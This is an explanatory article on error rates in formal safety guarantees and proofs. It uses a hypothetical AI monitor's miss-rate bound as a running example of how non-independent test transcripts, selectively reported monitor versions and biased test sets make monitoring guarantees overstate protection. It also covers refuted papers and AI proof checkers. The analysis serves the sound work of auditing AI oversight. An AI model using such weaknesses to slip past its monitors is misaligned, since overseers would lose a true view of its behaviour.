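# How often formal safety guarantees in machine learning papers contain errors

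## What a safety guarantee claims and where it can fail

A safety guarantee in machine learning is a claim that a system has a stated property, along with the theorem or statistical bound that supports the claim and the assumptions it needs. For example, a training method may come with a proof that there is a limit to how much it reveals about any person in its data, and an image classifier may come with a proof that small changes to a picture cannot change its label. Some recent guarantees concern monitors, which score an AI model's inputs, outputs or actions and flag those they classify as harmful. A monitor's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it fails to flag.

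A guarantee covers cases that nobody has tried, so a company or a regulator may want to base a decision on one. For the same reason, a wrong guarantee can go unnoticed for a long time. The error doesn't change how the system behaves, and it is in a proof or a script that few people look at again.

### A clean test on 300 transcripts

If a monitor flags all 300 harmful transcripts (records of an AI model's conversations and actions) in a company's test, its observed miss rate is zero, but its true miss rate may be higher. A monitor that misses one harmful transcript in a thousand would still flag all 300 about 74% of the time.

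The usual error bar is useless when no misses are observed. Its formula is √(m(1 − m)/n), where m is the observed miss rate and n the number of transcripts, so its width is zero when m = 0. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns about this case. Its simulations show that the problem extends beyond it. With 100 test questions, intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time contained it only 92.5% of the time.

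An exact bound takes a few lines. Call the true miss rate p, and assume that the transcripts are independent and that each has the same chance p of slipping past. The chance of no misses in 300 is then (1 − p)^300. This chance shrinks as p grows: it is 22% for a miss rate of 0.5%, 4.9% for 1%, and 0.2% for 2%. The bound is the value of p at which it equals 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

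A monitor with a miss rate above 0.99% would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of catching all 300 transcripts, so the company reports with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 1%. A single miss would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial*, derives the general bound for any number of misses, which goes back to Clopper and Pearson in 1934. When a test of n transcripts has no misses, the bound is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety staff use the same shortcut when a trial shows no cases of a side effect. By this rule, a bound of 0.1% requires 3,000 transcripts without a miss.

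The 95% is the confidence level of the method. Whatever the true miss rate, at least 95 in 100 tests of this kind yield a bound at or above it. This does not mean that this particular bound has a 95% chance of being true. Suppose every monitor on a market misses 2% of harmful transcripts. About one in 430 would pass the test with no misses by luck, and each of those would get a false bound of 1%. The method would still have kept its 95%, because nearly all the other monitors would have had enough misses to put their bounds at or above 2%. The 95% also holds only if all the assumptions behind the calculation are correct, as *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains.

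To get a probability about this one monitor, we have to assume how likely each miss rate was before the test. If every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely, the formula that Bowyer and colleagues recommend gives a 95% probability that the miss rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/301), which is again 0.99%. But this result depends on the odd assumption that a miss rate between 90% and 91% was as plausible as one between 0% and 1%.

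Few people distinguish these readings. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six statements about a 95% confidence interval. All six were false, but only about 2% of the participants rejected all of them, and experience made almost no difference. Lytsy and colleagues also found surveys whose answer keys endorsed a wrong reading.

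### Six places for an error

An error in the company's claim could be in the proof, the theorem's statement, the assumptions, the code and arithmetic, the data, or the reader's interpretation.

The proof here is so short that it has little room for mistakes, while a thirty-page proof has more. A careless author might write that the bound equals 3/n, when 3/n is only an approximation. This error is harmless because 3/n is always slightly above the exact value.

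Errors in the statement are easier to make. "A monitor with no misses in n tests has a miss rate of at most 3/n" is false because it omits the 95% confidence level. It also omits a subtler condition, that the monitor was chosen before the test. Suppose a team builds twenty versions, each with a true miss rate just over the bound, tests each on n fresh transcripts and reports one that had no misses. The chance that at least one version has no misses is 64%. A theorem about "the monitor that the team selects" would therefore need a different proof and a weaker bound.

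Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Harmful transcripts are hard to collect, so a tester may write 30 attack templates and reword each ten times. If the monitor catches either all ten versions of a template or none, the test contains 30 independent observations rather than 300, and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%. Bowyer and colleagues describe the same problem in reading tests with several questions per passage. In their simulations, every interval that ignored the grouping was wrong on small samples, and so was the standard correction for it.

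Code can introduce errors even when the formula is correct, though some are harmless. The SciPy function that Bowyer and colleagues point to for the exact interval splits the 5% between a lower and an upper end, so for 300 clean transcripts it returns a more cautious bound of 1.2% instead of 1.0%. But a script that silently drops every transcript on which the monitor timed out can make the bound too low. If there were five such transcripts, all misses, the observed miss rate would be 5 in 305, or 1.6%, which is already above either bound.

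The data can be wrong even when the proof and code are right. Suppose the company's staff found their harmful transcripts by looking through what an earlier version of the monitor had flagged. The test set would then leave out the cases that the monitor is most likely to miss. This could count as a failed assumption, since the theorem requires the test cases to resemble the ones in use, but a mathematician could not find it by reading the paper alone. The paper shows that the theorem needs independence, and only someone who knows how the staff collected the transcripts can tell whether they meet that requirement.

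Finally, a guarantee can fail because readers misinterpret it. A bound of 1% applies to the average over transcripts like those in the test, so a monitor could miss every harmful transcript in one rare language and still stay under 1% overall. Readers can also mistake an estimate for a bound. Scholz describes a common habit of pretending that the next trial will be the first failure, which for the 300 transcripts gives an estimate of 1/301, or 0.33%. This is a reasonable estimate, but as an upper bound it has a confidence level of only 63%.

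### How bad an error can be

The mildest error is a typo that any reader corrects in passing. A repairable error is worse. It is a wrong step or a missing condition that the authors can fix without losing the main claim. Theorems that are false as stated are more serious. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about the proof assistant Lean, gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that does not exclude zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it. Requiring positive numbers corrects the statement. The most serious errors are claims that no added condition can make true.

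The size of an error is a poor guide to how serious it is. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and three of them were retracted because of a sign error, according to Xena.

In mathematics, most theorems with flawed proofs seem to be true. The essay *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* describes how Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's papers for a collected edition. She fixed all of them without major changes to the theorems, except for a late attempt to prove the continuum hypothesis. The essay also cites Ralph Boas, an editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, who said that most new results were true but perhaps half the proofs were wrong. This evidence is anecdotal, as the essay acknowledges.

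An easily repaired error in a safety guarantee can still matter, because the guarantee includes a number that the repair can change. Hilbert's theorems, by contrast, mostly had to be true or false. If the 300 transcripts turn out to come from 30 templates, the fix takes one line and the theorem still holds, but the bound rises from 1% to 9.5%. For the person deciding about deployment, that is a substantive error, one that could change a paper's results or how people should read them.

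### Independent and exchangeable data

Data are independent when the outcome of one case carries no information about the outcome of another. The bound for the 300 transcripts requires independence because it multiplies 300 factors of (1 − p). Exchangeability is a weaker condition, requiring only that the joint distribution stay the same when the cases are reordered. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a small exchangeable example that is neither of these. With 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, two cases come out as (0,0) or (1,1) with probability 1/8 each, and as (0,1) or (1,0) with probability 3/8 each. Swapping the two cases leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the cases are exchangeable. They are not independent, because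 each case alone is a miss half the time, but after a miss in the first case the chance of a miss in the second drops to a quarter. An infinite exchangeable sequence, however, is always a mixture of independent sequences, by a theorem of de Finetti that *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) recounts. It is as if someone first drew a miss rate at random and then drew every case independently at that rate.

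If cases are exchangeable, a new case's score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 99 old scores, one new score and no ties, the new score is the lowest with probability 1/100. Conformal calibration relies on this fact to set a monitor's threshold from the ranked scores of past cases. Shuffling makes any fixed pool of transcripts exchangeable, but it can't make them independent, since the 300 reworded transcripts still come from 30 templates. Shuffling also doesn't help with an attack invented after the test, because that case was never in the pool.

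### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is software that accepts a proof only if every logical step is valid. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (Coq until 2025) among the systems in use. A formalization is a translation of a statement and its proof into the assistant's language. People used to write formalizations by hand, and the one for the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres took about 20 years of human work. AI systems now do much of this work, and Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines of Lean, took 11 days. For the company's monitor, the formal statement might be that if 300 outcomes are independent and each is a miss with probability p, then the computed bound falls below p at most 5% of the time. Lean can check a proof of that, but the proof assumes independence, and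 Lean can't check whether the transcripts satisfy that assumption. It also can't check whether the formal statement means the same thing as the paper's text. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this gap with AI mistranslations.

Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, can itself have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), traced the fault to a missing check in the code and found no flaw in the underlying theory. The file had also passed a week-old version of an independent checker because of an unrelated bug there. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of the report. In October they added four more kernels, one with a proof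 of its own consistency (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). For users who run all the kernels, a false theorem would now have to pass several separate programs, so a kernel bug is probably one of the less likely reasons for a checked guarantee to be wrong.

### Why the frequency of errors matters

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what the chance of an error does to a very small risk estimate. Their main case was the safety of particle colliders. When a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, they point out, it gives the chance on the condition that its own argument is sound. The overall chance has two parts:

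P(fail) = P(fail | argument sound) · P(sound) + P(fail | argument flawed) · P(flawed)

In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The total chance of catastrophe is therefore just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

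The same formula applies to a monitor, with a missed harmful transcript as the failure. Take a claimed miss rate of 0.1%, a 5% chance that the argument for it is flawed, and a miss rate of 20% if so:

0.001 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.00095 + 0.01 = 0.01095

The total miss rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the claimed 0.1%. Roughly nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so more testing of the same kind barely helps. If the company cuts its claimed rate tenfold, to 0.01%, the total only falls to 1.0%, whereas halving the chance of a flaw lowers it to 0.6%. The effect is proportionally smaller for more modest claims, so a claimed miss rate of 1% becomes about 2%. The 5% chance of a flaw used here is separate from the 5% left over by a 95% confidence level, which is the risk of bad luck in a test whose argument is sound.

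Ord and colleagues divide soundness further into an adequate theory, an adequate model and correct calculations. Correct calculations can still give a wrong answer if the model is inadequate. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. A second, independent argument reduces the risk of error. If two arguments for the monitor each have a 5% chance of being flawed, and either is enough to support the claim, both are flawed only 0.25% of the time and the overall miss rate drops to 0.15%. Two analyses of the same 300 transcripts would not be independent, because any flaw in the transcripts would affect both.

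The 5% and the 20% are guesses. Ord and colleagues concede that accurate values are out of reach, but hold that crude ones are enough to change how a calculation looks. Leaving the two numbers out sets the chance of a flaw to zero, which is also a guess, and one that hardly anybody would defend. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) similarly argues that the probabilities used in risk management are often imprecise and contested, but that whoever has to choose must work with them anyway.

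This reply rules out zero but does not show that 5% is right, and a critic who can pick both numbers freely can undermine any guarantee. The 20% is especially doubtful, because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven ran for five years with a gap in its safety argument, and when Tegmark and Bostrom closed the gap, the estimated risk fell. The 20% must therefore be an average over harmless and serious flaws. If the monitor still misses only 0.1% of harmful transcripts in three out of four cases where the argument is flawed, it must miss about 80% in the fourth to reach that average.

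Solving the formula for the flaw rate removes the need to guess it. With the 20% unchanged, the true miss rate stays within twice the claimed 0.1% only if at most about one argument in 200 is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones, and they treat retractions as a lower limit on serious flaws. One in 200, or 0.5%, is in the middle of that range.

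## What readers and AI checkers find in published papers

Readers who have counted errors in published papers have found far more than one flawed paper in 200. The mathematician George Bergman showed the computer scientist Leslie Lamport the 51 reviews he had written for *Mathematical Reviews*. From these, Lamport judged that Bergman had found an error in exactly a third of the papers. *Proof errors*, Bernstein's list of published proofs that turned out to be wrong, quotes Lamport's definition of an error as a false claim, in a theorem or its proof, "that the author believed to be correct".

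This definition excludes misprints, because an author who mistypes a formula still believes the right one. It includes everything from a slip in a minor lemma to a false main theorem, so the figure doesn't show how many of the 17 papers had a serious problem. The sample is also small. Even if the 51 papers had been a random sample of all mathematics papers, the exact 95% interval around one third would run from about 21% to 48%. Bergman may also have missed some errors, so the true share among these papers is a third or more.

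### Nine papers turned into programs

In *Run Your Research*, Klein, Clements and colleagues (2012) took nine papers from the 2009 International Conference on Functional Programming (ICFP) and rewrote their definitions in Redex, a language for writing executable models of programming languages. To test a claim that every program has some property, Redex generates random programs and looks for one that lacks it. These tests can disprove a theorem but can't prove it. The team found mistakes in all nine papers, and the papers' authors confirmed the ones described in *Run Your Research*.

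Some of these mistakes are trivial. One paper defined its language in Agda, a proof assistant, which checked that programs in the language are free of certain errors. The rules were then copied by hand into nearly three pages of figures, and one rule has "switch" where it should have "dswitch". Lamport wouldn't have counted this, since the authors knew the right rule. Another paper came with Coq proofs of all its results except those on automatic conversions that work for many types of data, and both of its mistakes were in an example of these conversions. In both papers, the computer had checked the central result but not the parts with the mistakes.

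A paper on memoization had a safety theorem that was false as stated. Memoization stores the results of function calls in a table so that a program can reuse them. The theorem said that a program ends up in the same state whether or not it uses the table. Random testing quickly produced a counterexample, in which the table already contained a wrong entry. The theorem does seem to hold for programs that start with an empty table, which is the important case, so the error is probably repairable. The repair would require defining what a correct non-empty table is and proving that every step keeps the table correct. Adding "with an empty table" to the theorem would not be enough, because the proof goes through a run one step at a time and the table fills up along the way.

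Other mistakes were in definitions that the proofs relied on. Jay McCarthy's paper on web applications had a pencil-and-paper proof of correctness, but testing found eight errors in its definitions. A lemma that the method needs was false because of four mistakes in the grammars. In a paper on program analysis, Midtgaard and Jensen forgot to say how their transformation treats constants, so one of their lemmas held only for programs without constants. A paper on the language Concurrent ML contained a mistake that was also in the released software. The mistake made a thread that should wait without using resources run forever.

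Klein and colleagues picked papers that looked suitable for Redex, so finding mistakes in all nine doesn't give an error rate for the whole field. If the nine had been a random sample, the calculation used for the 300 transcripts would put the share of papers with mistakes above 72%, with 95% confidence. This is well above Bergman's figure of one third, partly because Klein and colleagues counted copying errors and used a stricter method. A human reviewer can work out what the author meant by a faulty rule, while a computer runs the rule as written.

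### An encryption standard with a wrong proof

Most of these mistakes look fixable, like those that Taussky-Todd corrected in Hilbert's papers. Cryptography has worse examples. In 2004 Phillip Rogaway published a security proof for OCB2, a method of authenticated encryption, which keeps a message secret and lets the receiver detect any changes to it. OCB2 became an ISO standard, but in 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu pointed out an error in the proof and presented practical attacks.

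The proof for OCB2 contained an error, and no correction could make the claim true, because an attacker can do what the theorem ruled out. For 14 years, the proof gave people a reason to trust a property that OCB2 did not have. Ordinary testing would probably not have exposed the problem, because OCB2 encrypts and decrypts messages correctly and fails only when someone uses the attack.

Bernstein lists a similar error that went unnoticed even longer. David McGrew and Scott Fluhrer published a proof in 2007 for XCB, an encryption method used for purposes such as disk encryption. Two teams independently found an error in the proof in 2024, and one team described the risks for systems that use XCB.

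Bernstein's list of failed proofs shows that wrong proofs can have different outcomes, though it can't show how often proofs fail. Noel Baker's 1970 argument about complex functions had a flaw that later authors repeated in their own papers. In 2018 Lasse Rempe-Gillen and Dave Sixsmith showed that the correct answer was the opposite of Baker's. When another team found an error in a 2010 proof by Brandão and Plenio, it could say only that the main result was "not known to hold". Anyone relying on a safety guarantee would have to treat that outcome as a failure too, at least until someone found a new proof.

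### GPT-5 reads 2,500 machine learning papers

People can't read thousands of papers this closely. ICLR, a major machine learning conference, received 1,013 submissions in 2018 and 19,619 for 2026. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) therefore used OpenAI's GPT-5 to check a random sample of 2,500 published papers, spread evenly over the years, from ICLR, the conference NeurIPS and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR).

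Their checker first has GPT-5 read the paper and list objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, invalid proof steps, miscalculations, and numbers in the text that contradict a table. It ignores matters of judgment such as novelty or writing quality. GPT-5 then re-examines every item on the list, removes false alarms, and marks mistakes as potentially substantive if they could change some of the results, alter how people interpret them, or confuse a typical reader in a way that isn't obvious. The last criterion makes this category somewhat wider than substantive errors as defined above. A smaller model then sorts the mistakes by type. The process costs less than 50 cents per paper.

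The checker flagged at least one mistake in 2,481 of the 2,500 papers, and an average of 4.66 per paper. Mathematics and formulas accounted for 54.0% of the flagged mistakes, text for 31.4%, tables and figures for 9.3%, and cross-references for 5.3%. The mathematical category ranges from typos in equations to invalid proofs.

| Venue | Papers | Flagged mistakes per paper | Papers with a potentially substantive mistake | Flagged mistakes per paper, earliest and latest years |
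|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, 2018–2025 | 1,600 | 4.49 | 23.8% | 4.1 (2018), 5.2 (2025) |
| NeurIPS, 2021–2025 | 500 | 4.68 | 30.8% | 3.8 (2021), 5.9 (2025) |
| TMLR, 2022–2025 | 400 | 5.28 | 36.0% | 5.0 (2022–23), 5.5 (2025) |

The venues' averages differ partly because their samples cover different years. The ICLR sample goes back to 2018, when papers had fewer flagged mistakes, which lowers its average. In 2025 alone, NeurIPS had the highest average of the three and ICLR the lowest.

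The average number of flagged mistakes per paper rose at every venue, and it rose most at NeurIPS, by 55% in four years. Chance can't explain the NeurIPS increase of 2.1 mistakes, because the standard error that Bianchi and colleagues report for the overall average implies an uncertainty of only about 0.2 for a single year of NeurIPS papers. But NeurIPS began to require appendices in the main file only in 2024–2025, so the later files could contain more text in which to find mistakes. To test this, the team reran the checker on only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper, the maximum length of the main text. Both the average number of mistakes and the share of papers with a potentially substantive one still increased, so longer appendices don't explain the whole rise, though they may account for part of it.

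### How many of the mistakes are real

The average of 4.66 includes false alarms and leaves out mistakes that the checker missed. Bianchi and colleagues went through all 316 flags in 60 papers by hand and confirmed 263 as real mistakes, a precision of 83.2%. To measure recall, the share of mistakes that the checker catches, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers that members of the team had co-written. The checker found 60% of them on average over three runs.

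Multiplying the average by the precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by the recall adds the missed mistakes:

4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5

This gives about 6.5 mistakes per paper, but the estimate is rough because neither rate comes from a random sample of mistakes. The 60 papers used to measure precision all had at least one flag for a potentially substantive mistake. About 73% of the 2,500 papers had no such flag, and the team did not check how many of the other flags in those papers were real. If the precision for the whole sample were 60%, the estimate would drop to 4.7.

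The recall could instead be too high. Authors and reviewers have already missed the mistakes that remain in a published paper, while nobody had screened the planted ones. Natural mistakes may therefore be harder to find, even though the team made some of the planted ones difficult. If the checker catches only 40% of natural mistakes, the estimate rises to 9.7. For mathematical mistakes alone, where the recall on planted errors was 66.7%, the same calculation gives about three per paper.

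Software that converts PDFs to text caused many of the false alarms. One paper had a correct statistical bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. The software dropped the square root, and the checker reported the resulting 1/n as an error. GPT-5 also objected to a paper's clearly defined use of z for a list of probabilities, probably because other authors use z for something else.

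The human reviewers and the checker often disagreed about which mistakes were substantive. The checker marked 76 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as substantive, and the reviewers agreed on 62 of those. They added 24 that the checker had marked as minor. One of these was the false claim that the product of two positive semidefinite matrices is always positive semidefinite, which a corollary in a 2023 NeurIPS paper depended on. The reviewers also disagreed among themselves, and Bianchi and colleagues advise caution with the exact counts.

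The shares in the table can be adjusted in a similar way. Across all three venues, the checker flagged a potentially substantive mistake in 27% of papers. If 83.2% of these flags point to real mistakes, and reviewers agree that 62 of every 76 real ones are substantive, then about two-thirds of the flags are correct. That leaves roughly 18% of papers with a substantive mistake, not counting any that the checker missed or rated as minor.

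This rate is 36 times the flaw rate of one in 200 that a monitor with a claimed miss rate of 0.1% could tolerate in the earlier example. But the two rates measure different things, because most of the 2,500 papers presumably contain no safety guarantee, and a substantive mistake can have little to do with a paper's main claim. One ICLR paper, for instance, listed 30 million pairs for a dataset that had about 0.3 million. Still, if one in 36 of the papers with a substantive mistake had it in the argument for a guarantee, the flaw rate would reach one in 200.

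### Three mistakes in theorems

A 2020 ICLR paper on optimal control tries to bound a learned model's error in predicting how a system responds to any sequence of actions. The data came from actions chosen uniformly at random. To get from the random actions to a particular sequence, the paper reweights each action by the ratio of its probability in the sequence to its probability in the data, and assumes that this ratio can't exceed a certain constant. But a particular sequence puts all its probability on one action at each step, and a random choice from a continuous range has zero chance of hitting exactly that action. The ratio therefore doesn't exist, and the bound fails. According to the human reviewer, this mistake invalidates three of the paper's four main theoretical results. A safety guarantee for a monitor would contain a similar mistake if it relied on tests against random attacks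 but claimed a bound for whichever attack an adversary picks.

In a 2021 ICLR paper on neural networks that take graphs as input, the error was in the theorem's statement. According to the theorem, a network gives different outputs for different graphs as long as each of its component functions gives different outputs for different inputs. The human reviewer refuted this with two graphs, each made up of two unconnected nodes. The nodes carry the numbers 0 and 2 in graph A, and 1 and 3 in graph B. The network's single layer swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, which turns A's numbers into 1 and 3, and B's into 0 and 2. The network then pools the numbers from before and after the layer without regard to order. For both graphs the pool contains 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the outputs are the same.

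A 2024 ICLR paper had an error that was easier to repair. The paper defined the size of a matrix as the sum of the distances between its columns. Its proof that this size has the properties of a norm, a mathematical measure of length, left out an absolute value and treated the triangle inequality as an equation. GPT-5 suggested fixing both, and the reviewer agreed that this made the proof correct. But a norm can be zero only for the zero matrix, and the sum of distances is zero for every matrix whose columns are all the same. Unless the paper deals with this case elsewhere, both GPT-5 and the reviewer missed another error.

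The checker proposed fixes for 207 of the 240 confirmed mistakes, and the team judged 157 of those fixes (75.8%) correct. In the abstract, Bianchi and colleagues describe the 75.8% as a share of the identified mistakes, but 157 out of 240 is 65%. For the 33 mistakes without a proposed fix, the checker reported that there was no immediate fix, typically because the paper contradicted itself or would have needed substantial rewriting.

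### What AI checkers miss

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a wider range of systems: models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and two commercial review tools. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 errors. The worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, because they tended to miss different errors. Running the same model three times uncovered no additional errors, so an author who wants a second opinion is better off using a different model.

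The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. Litvak had deleted one paper's disclosures about preregistration (a public record of the planned analysis, made before the study) and its statement that it reported all measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the one that gave the result they wanted. A careful reviewer would have asked about the missing information.

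A monitor's guarantee can have the same gap. If a team builds twenty versions of its monitor and reports only one, checking the mathematics won't reveal the other nineteen. A missing condition in a theorem is fairly easy to notice, because a counterexample exposes it, as happened with the memoization paper. Bianchi and colleagues told their checker not to assess experimental design, so their count probably includes few omissions like unreported versions.

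The catch rate also depends on which errors the tester plants. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models found almost every error. Litvak made the harder set by deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. Both the errors and their mix were artificial, since Litvak chose evenly from a list of categories and nobody knows how common each category is in real papers. Still, a University of Chicago group used the same method on papers from eight subject areas and got a similar result. Its best setup found 71.6% of the planted errors. Litvak ran the tests between March and June 2026, so newer models may do better.

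False alarms also limit how useful AI checkers are. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, to catch its 71 errors, and Litvak did not check whether the remaining comments were right. Systems that caught more errors generally made more comments too. An author would have to sort through all of them and might stop before reaching an important one.

### Checking papers before publication

A mistake is easier to fix before other researchers build on the paper, and some publishers have begun to offer AI checks at that stage. Litvak reports that the American Economic Association and the Econometric Society have partnered with Refine.ink, the other commercial tool in the test, to add its assessments to their journals' submission process. Refine.ink caught 57 of the planted errors at about $50 per paper, while GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per paper. Refine.ink also found some errors that the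 other systems missed.

In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, the mathematician Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes a small trial in which AI checked a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five of them, and all five were real. One was in a 2023 paper that Castillo-Ramirez had co-written, where a proof described certain functions incorrectly. A co-author had noticed the problem a few months earlier, and the theorem still seems to hold. In other papers, the AI found counterexamples to the theorems themselves.

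Five correct flags out of five are too few to establish high precision. The exact binomial bound shows, with 95% confidence, only that at least 55% of such flags are real. But false alarms matter less when flags are quick to check. If someone reports that a lemma fails for n = 2 and shows why, a mathematician can confirm it in minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks.

A paper without flags is harder to interpret, because Castillo-Ramirez doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed. Suppose a third of papers contain an error, and a checker finds it 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A paper without flags then still has a one-in-six chance of containing an error. The check has halved the risk, which is worthwhile, but the remaining risk is far too high for a guarantee. Translating papers into Lean, as Google DeepMind's Formal Papers project does, is more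 thorough, but Castillo-Ramirez considers it too slow and expensive to do for every paper.

Castillo-Ramirez would like journals to run an AI check on every submission and have referees examine the concrete objections, and would like each published paper to have a public record of reported mistakes. Journals now rarely print corrections, and many mistakes are known only to specialists.

### Errors in papers written by AI

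AI systems now write mathematical papers faster than specialists can read them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. According to the company's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took on average the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts and recorded the reason in the repository's change log. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on a construction that failed with it. Like the 300 transcripts written from 30 templates, the 722 manuscripts are not independent of one another, so an error in one can affect every paper built on it.

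Three out of 722 is 0.4%, close to the tolerable rate of one in 200. But this is only a lower bound on the share of manuscripts with a serious error, because it includes only problems found within a day. Bergman's figure of one third came from a specialist who read each paper closely enough to review it, and nobody could have read 722 manuscripts that way in 24 hours. If a third of these manuscripts contained an error by Lamport's definition, about 240 would be affected. Bergman's rate may not apply here, though, because the manuscripts come from a different kind of author and many have passed a stricter check.

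OpenAI published Lean formalizations for many of the proofs and promised more. Lean would reject a proof broken by a sign error, so any remaining errors of this kind are most likely in the manuscripts without a formalization. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to some of the papers, quotes the repository's description, in which OpenAI acknowledged that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." The company also noted that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification. A fair error rate would therefore require separate counts for the formalized and unformalized manuscripts, and readers would have to check the unformalized ones.

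Some mathematicians also want people to read the formalized results. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority". Friedman doesn't claim to know that OpenAI's results are true without first studying them and becoming convinced.

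## Papers translated into Lean: what was refuted and what was mistranslated

AI can also use Lean to check papers that people wrote. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, released in early December 2026, is a public collection of mathematics and computer science papers that the company's Gemini 4 model translated into Lean. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), describes the process. Gemini 4 restates a paper's definitions and theorems in Lean and tries to write proofs that Lean accepts. When it can't prove a statement, it sometimes looks for a counterexample instead, which Lean also checks. If a counterexample disproves one of the paper's main claims, the paper's entry lists the claim under "Refuted Key Results". Gemini 4 sometimes also proposes a corrected statement and proves it.

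In the collection, 1,109 papers have a refuted key result. Reports disagree about the total number of papers, possibly because the files went online over several days. DoNews' *谷歌用AI形式化验证2.4万篇数学论文，1109篇关键结论被证伪* (2026) gives about 24,000, and Noles' *DeepMind turned 28,000 papers into code* (2026) gives nearly 28,000. The most exact count is 25,031, from miho's Czech news item *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku*. The share of papers with a refuted key result is 4.4% using that count, and 4.0% to 4.6% using the others. About 75% of the papers have lesser remarks, such as notes on differences in wording.

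These papers are not a random sample of the literature. About 90% date from 2021 to 2026, and some are preprints that no referee has reviewed. The entries are tagged "agent-reviewed" and "not-contacted", meaning that AI agents reviewed the translation and nobody had asked the paper's authors about it.

### A loss without a minimum

One of the papers in which Gemini 4 found an error is about Bayesian learning, which updates the probabilities of possible models as data come in. Parts of its argument assume that the loss, a number that measures how badly a model does, reaches a minimum. Gemini 4 found a counterexample, a loss that falls towards zero as its input x grows but never reaches it.

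The function e^(−x) is positive for every x but has no smallest value, because e^(−(x+1)) is always smaller than e^(−x). For a loss like this, a proof that starts from the x with the smallest loss relies on a point that doesn't exist, so everything derived about that point is unsupported.

Such losses are common in machine learning. If a linear classifier separates its training examples perfectly, doubling all its weights makes it more confident in the right answers, which lowers the standard logistic loss. Doubling them again lowers the loss further, so no set of weights is the best.

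The gap affects several of the paper's theorems. Gemini 4 added the missing condition and proved the corrected versions in Lean. According to 新智元, DeepMind treats this flaw in the assumptions as repairable in its notes. But if the added condition is that the loss has a minimum, the theorems no longer cover the classifier above, and a company that relied on one of them would have to check that its own loss function has a minimum.

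A different repair can avoid this restriction by choosing a point where the loss is within a small ε of its lower limit. Such a point always exists. For e^(−x), one such point is x = ln(1/ε), where the loss is exactly ε. This repair works only if the rest of the proof still holds with that small difference.

### Flags with and without a repair

Some of the other flags are more serious. miho describes a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Modern Dynamics* about ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages in changing systems. According to the paper, certain averages should approach 1, but in Gemini 4's counterexample their real part stays at one half, so they cannot. The disputed claim is also in the journal version, so an outdated preprint can't explain the flag. Gemini 4 suggested repairing this claim with another method of approximation, but it found several other problems in the paper that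 it could not fix.

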